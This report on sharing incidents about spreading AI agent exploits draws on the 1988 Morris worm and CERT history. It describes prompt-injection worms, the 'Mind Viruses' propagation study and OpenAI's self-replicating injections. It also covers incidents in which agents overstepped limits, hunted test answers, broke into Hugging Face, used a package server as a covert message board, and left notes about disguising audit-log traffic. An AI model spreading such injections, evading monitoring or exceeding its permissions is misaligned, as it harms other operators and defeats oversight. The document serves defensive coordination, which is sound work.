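# Cross-operator incident sharing for spreading AI agent exploits

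## What does a computer emergency response team do, and why propose one for AI agents?

A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives reports of security problems, checks them, coordinates fixes and warns those exposed. The first opened in Pittsburgh at the end of 1988, weeks after a self-copying program clogged much of the internet. Governments, universities and companies in many countries have since set up their own. Some researchers and officials now want a similar service for AI agents, meaning software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps.

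A hypothetical case illustrates the problem. Firm A, a freight broker, has an agent that reads and acts on the company's email. One morning an email arrives containing a passage meant for the agent rather than a person. The agent treats the passage as an instruction, sends out a customer list, and copies the passage into its next message to firm B, a haulier with its own agent. B's staff happen to notice something odd and block the message. An hour later, firm C, which also deals with A, gets the same message without any warning. A hasn't noticed anything, B has never heard of C, and neither has a duty to warn C or knows whom to call to get a warning to it.

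A, B and C are operators, organisations that run agents for their own use or for their customers. A developer makes the model or the software that turns it into an agent. The passage in the email is a prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as the agent's readiness to follow instructions in its email, and an exploit is a working method of using that weakness. A spreading exploit makes a compromised agent pass the attack on to other agents.

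In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) follow the OECD in defining an AI incident as an event that involves an AI system and in which harm has occurred. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. By these definitions, A has had an incident and B a near miss. Drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry, they found proposals for reporting attacks on AI systems in general and agent failures that involve no attacker, but no standard for reporting attacks on agents.

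### The worm of November 1988

In 1988 the internet linked some 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, laboratories and government agencies, and nobody ran the whole network. On the evening of 2 November a program by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began to copy itself from machine to machine. It exploited flaws in two common utility programs, guessed passwords, and used each computer's list of other machines that could connect without a password. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, calls it a worm because it ran and spread on its own, whereas a virus has to attach itself to another program. The worm deleted nothing, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until many were too overloaded to do other work.

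Press accounts put the number of infected machines at 6,000, a figure based on a guess. On the Thursday evening, MIT staff told a television crew that there were 60,000 machines on the internet and suggested that a tenth of MIT's own 2,000 had caught the worm. Reporters then applied that tenth to the whole internet. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) admit in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the tenth was "a pure guess". *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also gives an estimate of between 1,000 and 3,000 from a Harvard researcher who had asked users over the network. Spafford's estimate of under 5 percent likewise implies fewer than 3,000 infected machines.

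The defenders understood the worm fairly quickly but had more trouble telling each other about it. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, about ten hours after the worm started, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, posted an anonymous note to a network mailing list with three steps that would stop it. The note took 26 hours to reach MIT, according to the chronology in the US Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). Sites caused much of the delay themselves by turning off their mail because the worm came in that way, even on machines that relayed mail for others. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake, since the worm had other ways in and the instructions for stopping it travelled largely by mail. Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Lab recognized the problem at 3:10 that morning, when he put up a notice that mail would stay off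 until someone had found a cure and a way to tell everyone about it without email.

Spafford's timeline lists many warnings and findings that were delayed or lost. People at Berkeley, Purdue, MIT and Rochester each worked out, on the same Thursday, how the worm got through a utility called finger. The Berkeley discoverer emailed his colleagues just after eight in the morning, but they didn't read the message for more than twelve hours. A mailer fault kept Purdue's explanation on Purdue's own machines. MIT phoned Berkeley but posted nothing. The patches Berkeley sent out that evening arrived corrupted. Spafford, who was at Purdue, mistook the trouble for a hardware fault and asked for a restart while a warning sat unread in his mailbox.

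People also didn't know whom to tell or whom to believe. GAO found that researchers at Los Alamos received conflicting fixes and had no Unix expert on site to say which was reliable. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response, describes people on the telephone wondering whether the patch they were offered was itself a virus, and whether the person on the other end was really from MIT.

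Most sites were nonetheless clean by Friday evening. An "old-boy" network of Unix experts who knew one another did the work. It served its members, but many administrators outside it learned of the worm from newspapers or television.

### From one team to a forum of teams

On 8 November, over 75 researchers and administrators met for a post-mortem. They asked for a center where site managers could report problems and get solutions, a response team that officials could mobilise at short notice, and an emergency broadcast network of telephone lines with recorded instructions, in case the computer network went down. The US Department of Defense's assessment team wanted the center to run day and night and be able to verify the source of a fix.

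DARPA, the Pentagon research agency behind the early internet, provided the money. One of its officials, William Scherlis, had already proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November, according to Claims Journal (2015), DARPA's Craig Fields ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 6 December. Spafford credits a break-in on a military network on 29 November with prompting the decision. That is doubtful, because the Pentagon's memo, which officials cleared by telephone on 18 November, already mentions the Pittsburgh project. The break-in probably only sped up the process.

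The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) took its first call on the night of the announcement, and by the end of the week it had four people working part-time. A few months later, GAO found that it had a staff of five and over 100 outside specialists on call. It had no authority and could only make recommendations. Scherlis later told Communications of the ACM that the founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

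CERT/CC was chartered on the assumption that other networks would form their own teams, and several soon did. In October 1989 a worm called WANK spread through another network, DECnet. Analysts at separate sites examined it independently, and small errors in their analyses kept them from seeing that they all had the same worm. In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams set up a "CERT System" to coordinate with each other. It became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST, in 1992. To join, a new team needed a nomination from an existing member and the votes of two-thirds of the steering committee. The rule was meant to preserve trust among people who no longer all knew each other. By 1996 commercial teams made up 39 percent of the membership, and a task force worried that competition and client confidentiality would stop them from cooperating. Slayton and Clarke think the worry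 faded, partly because the same people kept moving between universities, government and firms.

### What happens to a report

Much of a coordinating team's work is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling the maker of a flawed product first and the public after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes it as gathering information from the people who find flaws, coordinating the sharing of that information among stakeholders, and disclosing the flaws and their remedies.

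If firm B sends in the message it blocked, someone has to answer, at any hour, and write down enough for a specialist to work with. Mark Zajicek, one of CERT/CC's original staff, had trained as an electrical engineer and had no background in computer security. He answered the phone, took notes and passed them to someone at the institute who had that background. A late-1990s handbook for new teams rated willingness to follow procedures well above technical experience.

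The team then verifies the report and ranks it against its other cases. CERT/CC notes that this step may be repeated, since each recipient may need to validate the report independently. Validation could be laborious for incidents involving agents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent assembles its tools, data sources and helper agents as it runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed in testing. A team that has B's email, but not the memory and permissions of A's agent, may be unable to reproduce what happened at A.

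In 1988, vendors did not always know who was using their flawed products. One told GAO that some of its machines reached buyers through contractors whose customers it didn't know. It also supported so many versions of Unix that one repair required about a dozen patches. When a flaw affects several makers' products, the coordinating team coordinates a fix among them and often an embargo, a period in which those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* has a heading, "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix", for flaws that have no clean repair.

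Once there is a fix, the team publishes an advisory, a public notice of what is wrong, which products are affected, and what to do about it. The advisory usually carries a CVE identifier, the public catalogue number of a specific software flaw. Some agent flaws already have one. The team then has to press vendors to supply patches and sites to install them. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches, and some sites could not ensure that fixes were installed because they did not know who their own systems managers were.

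### Whom could firm B call?

B could report its blocked email to several groups, and each would respond differently. The agent's developer may have a product security team, which handles flaws in that developer's own products. This team is the only one of these groups that can change the product, but it has little reason to warn the customers of a rival developer whose agent is vulnerable to the same text.

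A national or coordinating CERT works across vendors on behalf of a whole country or network. (Writers often call a CERT a CSIRT, for computer security incident response team, and the product kind a PSIRT; FIRST's *Team Types Within the Context of Services Frameworks* (2024) treats CSIRTs and PSIRTs as the two primary types.) An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership body through which firms in one industry exchange threat reports. If the freight trade had an ISAC and both B and C had joined, B could warn C through it. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI.

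A regulator can compel a firm to report and punish it for failing to, which CERT/CC never could. But a regulator collects reports in order to supervise, and warning C may not be part of its job. The roles overlap, however. EU law gives designated national teams the task of coordinating vulnerability disclosure, and many such teams also monitor the systems of the organisations they protect, according to a paper in the register of the Council of the European Union.

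### Before the attack and after it

These bodies handle two kinds of information that are easily confused. Flaw disclosure covers weaknesses that, as far as the finder knows, nobody has used yet, while incident sharing covers attacks that have already happened to someone and may reach others.

Vulnerability disclosure and incident sharing both failed in 1988. Around the time of one release of Berkeley's Unix, several people told Berkeley that the mail program came with a debugging feature switched on by default. The next release still had it on, and the worm used it, though there had been plenty of time for someone to follow up on the reports. Incident sharing failed on 3 November, when messages were lost or garbled and there was only one night to get them through.

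Someone who finds a flaw keeps quiet to protect everyone who lacks the fix, whereas a firm that has suffered an incident keeps quiet mostly to protect itself. According to OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, the security trade's rule of thumb is to publicise a flaw that attackers already know well, and to hold back one that few people know until vendors can patch it. That rule would seem to favour publicising an exploit that is already spreading. But publicity carries risks even then. The MIT and Berkeley teams withheld their reconstruction of the worm's code because they feared that someone would release a more damaging strain before enough sites had closed the holes. Even a patch reveals something about the flaw it fixes. Berkeley sent one out for its file-transfer program in October 1988, but other vendors had none ready, and intruders used the hole at Lawrence Livermore and the Mitre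 Corporation in November and December.

Not every AI incident belongs in this exchange of reports. A security incident involves an attacker, while a safety incident need not. The OECD piece gives an example of each. Amazon's Alexa recommended a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old without having been attacked, whereas someone allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make a trading agent transfer 55.5 ether out of a wallet. The piece argues that a security report needs additional information, such as how easily others could repeat the attack and which other products share the same components. Agents blur the distinction somewhat. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents overstepped their limits and gained unauthorised access to external systems. No outsider had compromised those agents, but for the operators of the external systems it was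 still a break-in.

### What an agent outbreak shares with 1988

Much of the 1988 situation applies to AI agents today. Many machines then ran closely related software (a Berkeley researcher estimated that about three-quarters of the internet ran Unix), and many agents now run on models from a few developers. The worm spread through links of trust that people had set up for convenience, much as A's agent could write to B's because the two firms do business. Each site was responsible only for itself, as each operator is now. And if an exploit travels by email, the obvious defence is again to shut off email, which would again hold up the warning.

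Fixes may be easier to distribute for AI agents than they were for software in 1988, when getting a patch to thousands of users could cost a vendor millions of dollars and many users never installed it. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can update it for all its customers at once, though it can't change the tools and permissions that each operator has added.

The community of experts that existed in 1988 is harder to replace. They mostly worked at universities, many had the source code, and they had little to lose by admitting that the worm had got in. Operators of agents are largely companies, some of them competitors, and few could name their counterparts at other firms. There is also less evidence from past attacks to support the proposal. Pustozerova and colleagues count relatively few documented attacks on AI systems outside the laboratory, and they cite studies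 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen credentials and other cheap methods. They still want preparation because the autonomy of agents could make the harm large, though this rests more on a judgement about future attacks than on documented ones.

Eichin and Rochlis trace the failure of Morris's worm to its faulty check against reinfection, which drove up the load on machines until their managers investigated and found it. Experts told GAO that a slightly better program could have stayed hidden for weeks. An agent that sends one extra email causes no such load, so its operator may have no reason to investigate.

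## How can an exploit pass between agents of different operators, and who can see it?

An exploit crosses from one operator's agent to another's when the first agent writes the attack text somewhere the second agent will read it. The two agents don't need the same developer or even the same model, as long as the text works on both. In the freight broker's case, the text passed through an email, but agents of different firms share several other channels.

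### Routes between firms

Email and workplace chat are the obvious routes, since an agent that handles correspondence usually has permission to read and send messages. Agents can also write to each other directly through agent-to-agent protocols, which are agreed formats for requests and replies. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, expect a common protocol to help agents from different organisations communicate efficiently over the internet. They also expect adoption to be harder between organisations than within one, because firms may choose incompatible protocols. That incompatibility would also make it harder for an exploit to pass between their agents.

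Exploits can also spread through shared files, though more slowly. An agent may copy the attack text into a spreadsheet, a shared document or a comment in a software project's code repository. The text stays there until another agent opens the file, perhaps a contractor's agent several weeks later. The contractor would then have no suspicious message to trace back.

An agent's memory usually belongs to one operator, so it doesn't by itself carry an exploit between firms, but it can preserve one between sessions. Many agents lose their context (the text the model is currently working from) when a session ends, then resume from notes they saved. If those notes include the attack text, an agent that read a malicious email on Monday can still spread the attack on Thursday of the following week.

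Marketplaces are the route that depends least on business relationships between operators. Operators can download skills from them for their agents, which are packaged instructions that often include code. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on an attack that enters an agent's context and files as soon as the agent runs contaminated installation instructions. A bad skill can reach operators who have never dealt with one another, so a firm that warned all its business partners might still miss most of those exposed.

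### The first worms for language models

In 2024, researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built a worm for AI email assistants and named it Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm. They tested it on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-source LLaVA, according to Elgan in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*.

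Papadopoulos and colleagues group Morris II with attacks that spread through retrieval memory. An assistant with this kind of memory stores incoming messages word for word and looks up relevant ones when it drafts a reply, so a malicious message can resurface in later drafts. The surrounding software copies the message, so the attacker does not have to persuade the model to pass it on. This is similar to an ordinary software flaw, and whoever builds the memory system can fix it.

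Other researchers have found strings of characters that make a model repeat them as soon as it reads them. These spread well, but an agent that has read one can't do any other work. Its operator would presumably notice, as system managers in 1988 noticed that their machines had become very slow.

### Spread by persuasion

The August 2026 study *Mind Viruses*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic, tested whether an agent could spread an idea in a way that is harder to notice, by persuading other agents to adopt it through ordinary messages. The study defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To create examples, the researchers had a language model rewrite candidate texts over several generations and kept the ones that spread best.

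In the first of two settings, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One was infected from the start through its instructions and could only send messages to its teammates. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its private memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread on almost every model tested. A belief in AI supremacy over humans spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents dropped their assigned work and wrote files meant to preserve the message. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent probed the cloud machine it was running on.

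The idea spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass it to the rest. This result is more relevant to a chain of firms, where an exploit has to survive being passed on by agents that its author never contacts.

The second setting tested that directly. Each agent had its own isolated computer, talked with one other agent for ten turns each, and then lost its context and kept only its files. One file held standing instructions, which the agent could edit and the software fed back to the model at every restart. The researchers took this design from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Infected agents then met new ones, and some chains reached ten hops.

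Here the researchers also tried viruses that carried an action. Four of them spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their actions were leaving a note that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly altering how the machine labelled saved code, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. A fifth, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku but had some success on Gemini. The table shows the outcome of attempts to pass on an action virus, by where the carrier had stored it.

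| Where the carrier kept the text | Share of later carriers | Next agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, planted by the researchers (first agent) | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Standing instructions, written by the agent itself | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Some other file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

After a small drop at the second hop, the rates stayed roughly level and were high enough for an outbreak to grow if each carrier meets two or more new agents. They stayed level mostly because the texts included instructions to copy them word for word. Where agents stored the text made a large difference. Those that had saved it outside their standing instructions often overlooked or dismissed it when they restarted. An operator who stops an agent from editing its own instructions would therefore remove much of the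 danger, at least from this type of attack.

Resistance varied between models, and more capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages are a poor guide to what would happen today. The differences between models still matter for reporting, because one operator may see nothing wrong while another that received the same email has an outbreak.

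### What a one-paragraph warning did

The researchers also added a paragraph to some agents' standing instructions that warned of "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". In the main comparison, no virus spread to agents with this paragraph. The warning also remained effective against new texts that the researchers evolved specifically to defeat it. They describe the effect as near-total immunity. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected agent to clean up its own instructions.

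This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a warning service. The paragraph described a general pattern and quoted no particular attack, so a similar alert could go out before anyone had fully analysed the exploit, and without giving every reader a working copy. But if a general warning works this well, operators could install it once and would need alerts less. How far either conclusion holds outside the laboratory depends on the attacker. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe their method of producing viruses as sufficient for their experiments, not as the best available, and they want others to test the defence harder, for instance by adapting known techniques for getting models to ignore their safety training.

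The virus also spread less among agents that had a task to do, mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and lost track of it. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted strangers' messages less. When the researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their method failed to produce a virus that spread through posts. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding conventional malware, a script that directly overwrote the agent's instructions.

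They consider mind viruses a real but currently limited threat. A virus takes considerable resources to make and may not work on the next model. It's also often unnecessary. An attacker who compromises one agent in a team typically already controls the underlying machine, and someone who wants to reach everyone on a social network can flood it with posts. They think this could change quickly as companies give agents specialised roles, since relaying a message through several other agents may then be the only way to reach one with valuable permissions.

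### Self-copying injections in office tools

OpenAI found a related attack while training its GPT-5.6 model to withstand prompt injections. It used GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models to find their weaknesses. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red works toward a goal by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again, and the company uses the results to train its products. OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist" on 25 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to 27 June, about three months earlier. OpenAI was deliberately looking for this kind of attack. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese press account of the post, OpenAI required the injection to make the target model repeat it in public output, in addition to meeting the attacker's usual goals.

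The injections in the post made the agent carry out a task for the attacker and copy the injection into its own output. In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. A hidden passage in the email made the assistant reply in Spanish and quote the whole email, including the passage, below its reply. Other examples did more damage. One agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file, and another removed a security check from a software build script. OpenAI found copying through email, files, code comments and, after a longer series of steps, the chat service Slack. The email and file attacks worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5.

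Cross points out that these examples show a single agent reproducing the injection, not a second agent receiving the copy and reproducing it again. All the tools were simulated, so no real messages were sent. OpenAI's post showed copying in the kind of tools that offices use, but without a chain, while the mind-virus study by Papadopoulos and colleagues showed long chains between agents that had little to do but talk to each other.

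OpenAI has made self-replication one of the goals GPT-Red pursues in training, so that future models will be exposed to such attacks before release. This should protect OpenAI's customers. Operators whose agents run on another developer's model benefit only indirectly, because that developer can learn from the post what to look for.

### No confirmed outbreak, and how anyone would know

According to CBINEWS, OpenAI had no indication as of late September 2026 that these injections had been part of a real security incident or had appeared anywhere outside model training. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched activity on the real Moltbook, which had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. They found several attempts to start something like a mind virus, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

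The laboratory results don't make an outbreak between firms look imminent either. In the mind-virus study, the researchers decided which agents met, and the agents started in nearly empty workspaces, already connected to an unfamiliar agent and with many turns to talk. Real agents often have long histories and full task lists, and their contact with outside agents may be brief. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes a more realistic setup, in which six agents had working email accounts, persistent file storage and unrestricted control of their machines for two weeks. Twenty researchers made ordinary requests of the agents or tried to cause mistakes, and the team found ten vulnerabilities. But one research team had set up all six agents, so the experiment didn't test whether an exploit could spread between firms.

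The absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, though, because outsiders can search Moltbook's public posts but not the private email of a broker, a haulier and their customers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also calls an increase in real-world interactions between agents "imminent", so there will be more such traffic to watch.

### What each party can see

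Suppose firm A, the broker, eventually becomes suspicious. It can read its own agent's log, which shows the email that came in, the customer list that went out, and the messages to B and C, but not what happened after those messages arrived. B can see that the bad message came from A but not where A got it, and C can see only what is in its own inbox.

Even A may find the log hard to interpret. If the text sat in the agent's memory for a week, the session that sent the message won't include the email that started it. The agent's own account may also be unreliable. In one of the coding trials, an infected Gemini agent's memory file described passing off the group's traffic as trusted and explaining the increase in the audit logs as routine maintenance. These files read a lot like science fiction, and the agent may not have done any of it, so an operator shouldn't depend on a compromised agent's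 notes to find out what happened.

A developer that serves its model over the internet has a wider view, because it receives the text each customer's agent sends to the model and the model's replies. If A, B and C all use the same developer, the same odd passage will appear in three customers' traffic, and the developer could in principle connect them. But it would have to be looking, and its contracts may restrict what it keeps or reads. If B's agent runs on a rival developer's model, each developer sees only part of the chain. If C runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer sees C's part.

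A marketplace can count how often operators have downloaded a skill, and perhaps identify which accounts did so. A list of those accounts would be useful for warning people. But the marketplace has no record of what the skill did after installation, or of whether an agent then passed the attack on by email to firms that never downloaded it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues had the transcripts from both sides of every conversation, so they could tell whether each failed hop was due to the carrier or the recipient. No operator, developer or marketplace has a record this complete for deployed agents. To reconstruct even the short chain from A to C, someone would have to combine records from at least three firms.

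Matching those records could also be difficult. When agents in the chain experiments paraphrased an idea, its content drifted from hop to hop, but it kept spreading. One text started as a claim that agents owed their existence to American technology and, several hops later, had become a document about the stability of the Linux computers they ran on. A search for the wording the first victim reported would not have found that version. Text search would work better on viruses that included instructions to copy them exactly, because their wording mostly stayed the same.

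Firms also need to know about infections at other firms in order to clean up. Once a sizeable share of agents carries a virus, Papadopoulos and colleagues warn, the operators may have to reset most of them at about the same time, or the remaining carriers will reinfect the rest. A single company can coordinate this internally, but when the agents belong to several companies, somebody has to know which ones are affected and get them to act together.

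### Whose agent was it?

B's staff may not even be able to tell who runs the agent that wrote to them. Chan and colleagues note that many online services tie an account only to a pseudonym, and that agents have no authentication system for dealing with each other comparable to the logins people use. They propose identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a registry links a car to its driver. A trusted intermediary could keep this information private and release it only to authorised parties.

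Such an intermediary would be useful to an emergency response team. B could report a message from an unknown agent, and the team could have the intermediary find and contact the operator without B learning its name. That would trace the message back one hop, to A. The team would then have to ask A where its agent got the text, and continue back along the chain, relying on another firm's cooperation at each step. Chan and colleagues also warn that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, so a scheme that covered half the market would leave many enquiries incomplete.

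### Agents that report on other agents

Chan and colleagues want systems built around agents, including one for incident reports that is open to humans and to agents that deal with other agents. Agents are worth including because B's agent reads a message from A's agent straight away, while A's staff don't observe the exchange and B's staff may not read the message for days, if at all.

Some agents in the mind-virus study wrote something close to a first draft of an incident report without being told to. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a virus in its own standing instructions, it removed the virus and warned the agent it was supposed to infect. It called the text a self-propagating worm and listed what the worm would have done to the other machine. In another trial, a warned agent changed an infected agent's mind, and the infected agent then wrote itself a note on the techniques the virus had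 used and which agent had caught it. Both texts went only to agents, so in a real deployment people might not have read them.

An agent that receives a warning from another agent can't easily tell it from an attack, since either could be an unexpected message from a stranger about changing its standing instructions. An agent that learned to obey such warnings would be easier to compromise. It would be safer for agents to report to their own operator or to a response team, and for people to decide what to send to others.

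A reporting service would also need to filter out false reports, some of which could come from compromised agents. In the trials with harmful ideologies, infected agents often plotted against teammates that hadn't joined them. One declared a holdout hostile and told the others to treat every change it made to the code as an attack. A service that acted on such a message would have isolated the healthy agent. An outsider could also invent thousands of agents to file complaints about a competitor. Identity binding would help because the service could count separate, identifiable operators instead of individual reports. The service could also require the original message as evidence and have a person check it before sending an alert.

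Even good filters would leave the sample of reports biased. An agent that falls for an exploit takes it for a legitimate instruction and has no reason to report it. Most reports will therefore come from agents that resisted, and reports of near misses will arrive sooner than reports of incidents. In the freight case, B's agent might file a report and A's almost certainly wouldn't. But B's report would include the message and the address it came from, which is enough for A to learn that it has a problem.

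## How did word travel in the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

The freight broker's case is hypothetical, but four real incidents between August 2025 and September 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice trouble involving agents and whom they tell. Attackers caused the first two by planting malicious code where programmers or agents would install it. The other two involved no attacker; agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their bounds during tests and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents shared working exploits with one another, but only within the company, so these two cases don't show how fast an attack would spread between operators. They are included here to test whether one firm tells another when the news is embarrassing.

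### The Nx build tool

On 26 August 2025 attackers published altered versions of Nx, a tool for building applications, on npm, a public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. The malware searched each victim's machine for passwords and keys, and instructed any AI coding agents it found there to help. BeyondMachines calls it the first documented malware to use AI command-line tools in this way. The malware then uploaded what it found to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts, whose names began with "s1ngularity-repository".

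A warning had come five days earlier. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that the Nx project added a flawed automation script to its code on 21 August, and that a security researcher, Adnan Khan, tweeted about the flaw about six hours later. The Nx team tried to remove the script the next afternoon, but it remained accessible. On 24 August an attacker used it to steal the token that let the project publish to npm. Anyone who tested the fix would have had two days to notice that it hadn't worked. CERTs routinely check fixes, and a coordinator might also have persuaded Khan to hold the tweet until someone had checked this one.

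The attack began at 6:32 p.m. US Eastern time, when the first malicious version appeared. At 8:30, a user opened a public bug report on the project's GitHub page. The attackers released their last versions seven minutes later, and npm removed all the malicious versions at 10:44. The project's postmortem, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* (2025), puts the attack at four hours, which fits these times better than BeyondMachines' figure of five hours and twenty minutes. Although the attack was short, Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* estimates that thousands of developers had data stolen, including keys that attackers could later use to tamper with other software.

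The shared malware registries listed the packages the next day. OSV's *Malicious code in @nx/devkit (npm)* (2025) dates from 12:42 in the afternoon, sixteen hours after the user's report. Its summary, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) repeats, describes code that scans the file system, collects credentials and posts them to GitHub, but doesn't mention agents. A company that makes coding agents could have missed this attack when searching such summaries for attacks on its product. Yet these companies could have made their agents refuse the malware's instructions, even on machines whose owners hadn't heard of the bad packages, which npm couldn't do. A channel that sent them the user's report that evening would have helped more than a faster registry entry.

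### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent program whose design the mind-virus researchers copied. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill there. According to Secure Blink, attackers uploaded the first malicious skills, at least 14 of them, between 27 and 29 January 2026, and there were over 230 malicious packages on ClawHub and GitHub by 1 February.

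Koi Security, a security firm, then audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 335 of these directed users to install a fake prerequisite, which was a program for stealing data from Macs. Koi's researcher, Oren Yomtov, worked with his own OpenClaw agent, Alex, and Koi wrote its blog post from Alex's point of view, according to SC Media. By 3 February, several security firms had published on the campaign. It had become widely known a week after the first upload, which is reasonably fast for a marketplace with so little moderation.

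The problem was that each firm counted separately. Unit 42 compares some of the results. Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17 percent of the skills it analysed, Koi's audit works out at 12 percent, and Trend Micro confirmed the Mac malware on its own. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) adds the security firm Snyk's count of 283 skills out of 3,984, but these were skills that leaked passwords and keys, often through bad design. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that researchers had traced 1,184 bad packages to 12 accounts by 5 February. Koi called the campaign ClawHavoc, while the response team at the Chinese firm Antiy tracked it as TrojanOpenClaw PolySkill.

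These counts could all be right, since the firms looked at different sets of skills in different weeks and didn't all define a bad skill the same way. But operators had no single place to check whether a particular skill was safe, and the marketplace had no agreed list to work from. One account had uploaded 677 of the 1,184 packages, so closing it would have removed more than half of them, yet many packages stayed available after the first takedowns.

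Within days, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, which would have been useful a week earlier. Reports can lead to a bad skill being removed from the marketplace, but people who have already installed it keep their copy. A shared channel could have merged the firms' findings under one name and sent ClawHub a single list of bad skills. ClawHub could then have warned the accounts that had downloaded any of them.

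### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet, and the agents went looking for the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

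Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as a swarm of AI agents running on an unknown model. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to a downloadable model on its own machines. Although a filter can't easily distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's, a developer with a contact line for victims could have treated the blocked requests as the start of an incident report.

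On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert notified OpenAI of odd activity inside its research network, but the activity seemed unrelated to the news about Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

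Hugging Face learned whose agents had put code on its servers nine days after the first code appeared there. For the last few of those days, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the answer. If Hugging Face had given the server name and the storage account to a trusted third party, that party could have asked OpenAI about them immediately. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found these clues, so a match on 17 July may not have been possible. A match that day would have come too late to prevent the break-in. It would have helped OpenAI most, because its agents kept attacking its own network until 19 July and by then had full control of a research cluster.

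Earlier warnings existed, but they stayed inside OpenAI. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a package server called Artifactory as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the same message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the server crashed on 4 July, the leaders who handled the incident didn't know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. An exchange between firms wouldn't have helped with that, because the information hadn't yet passed from one team to another within OpenAI.

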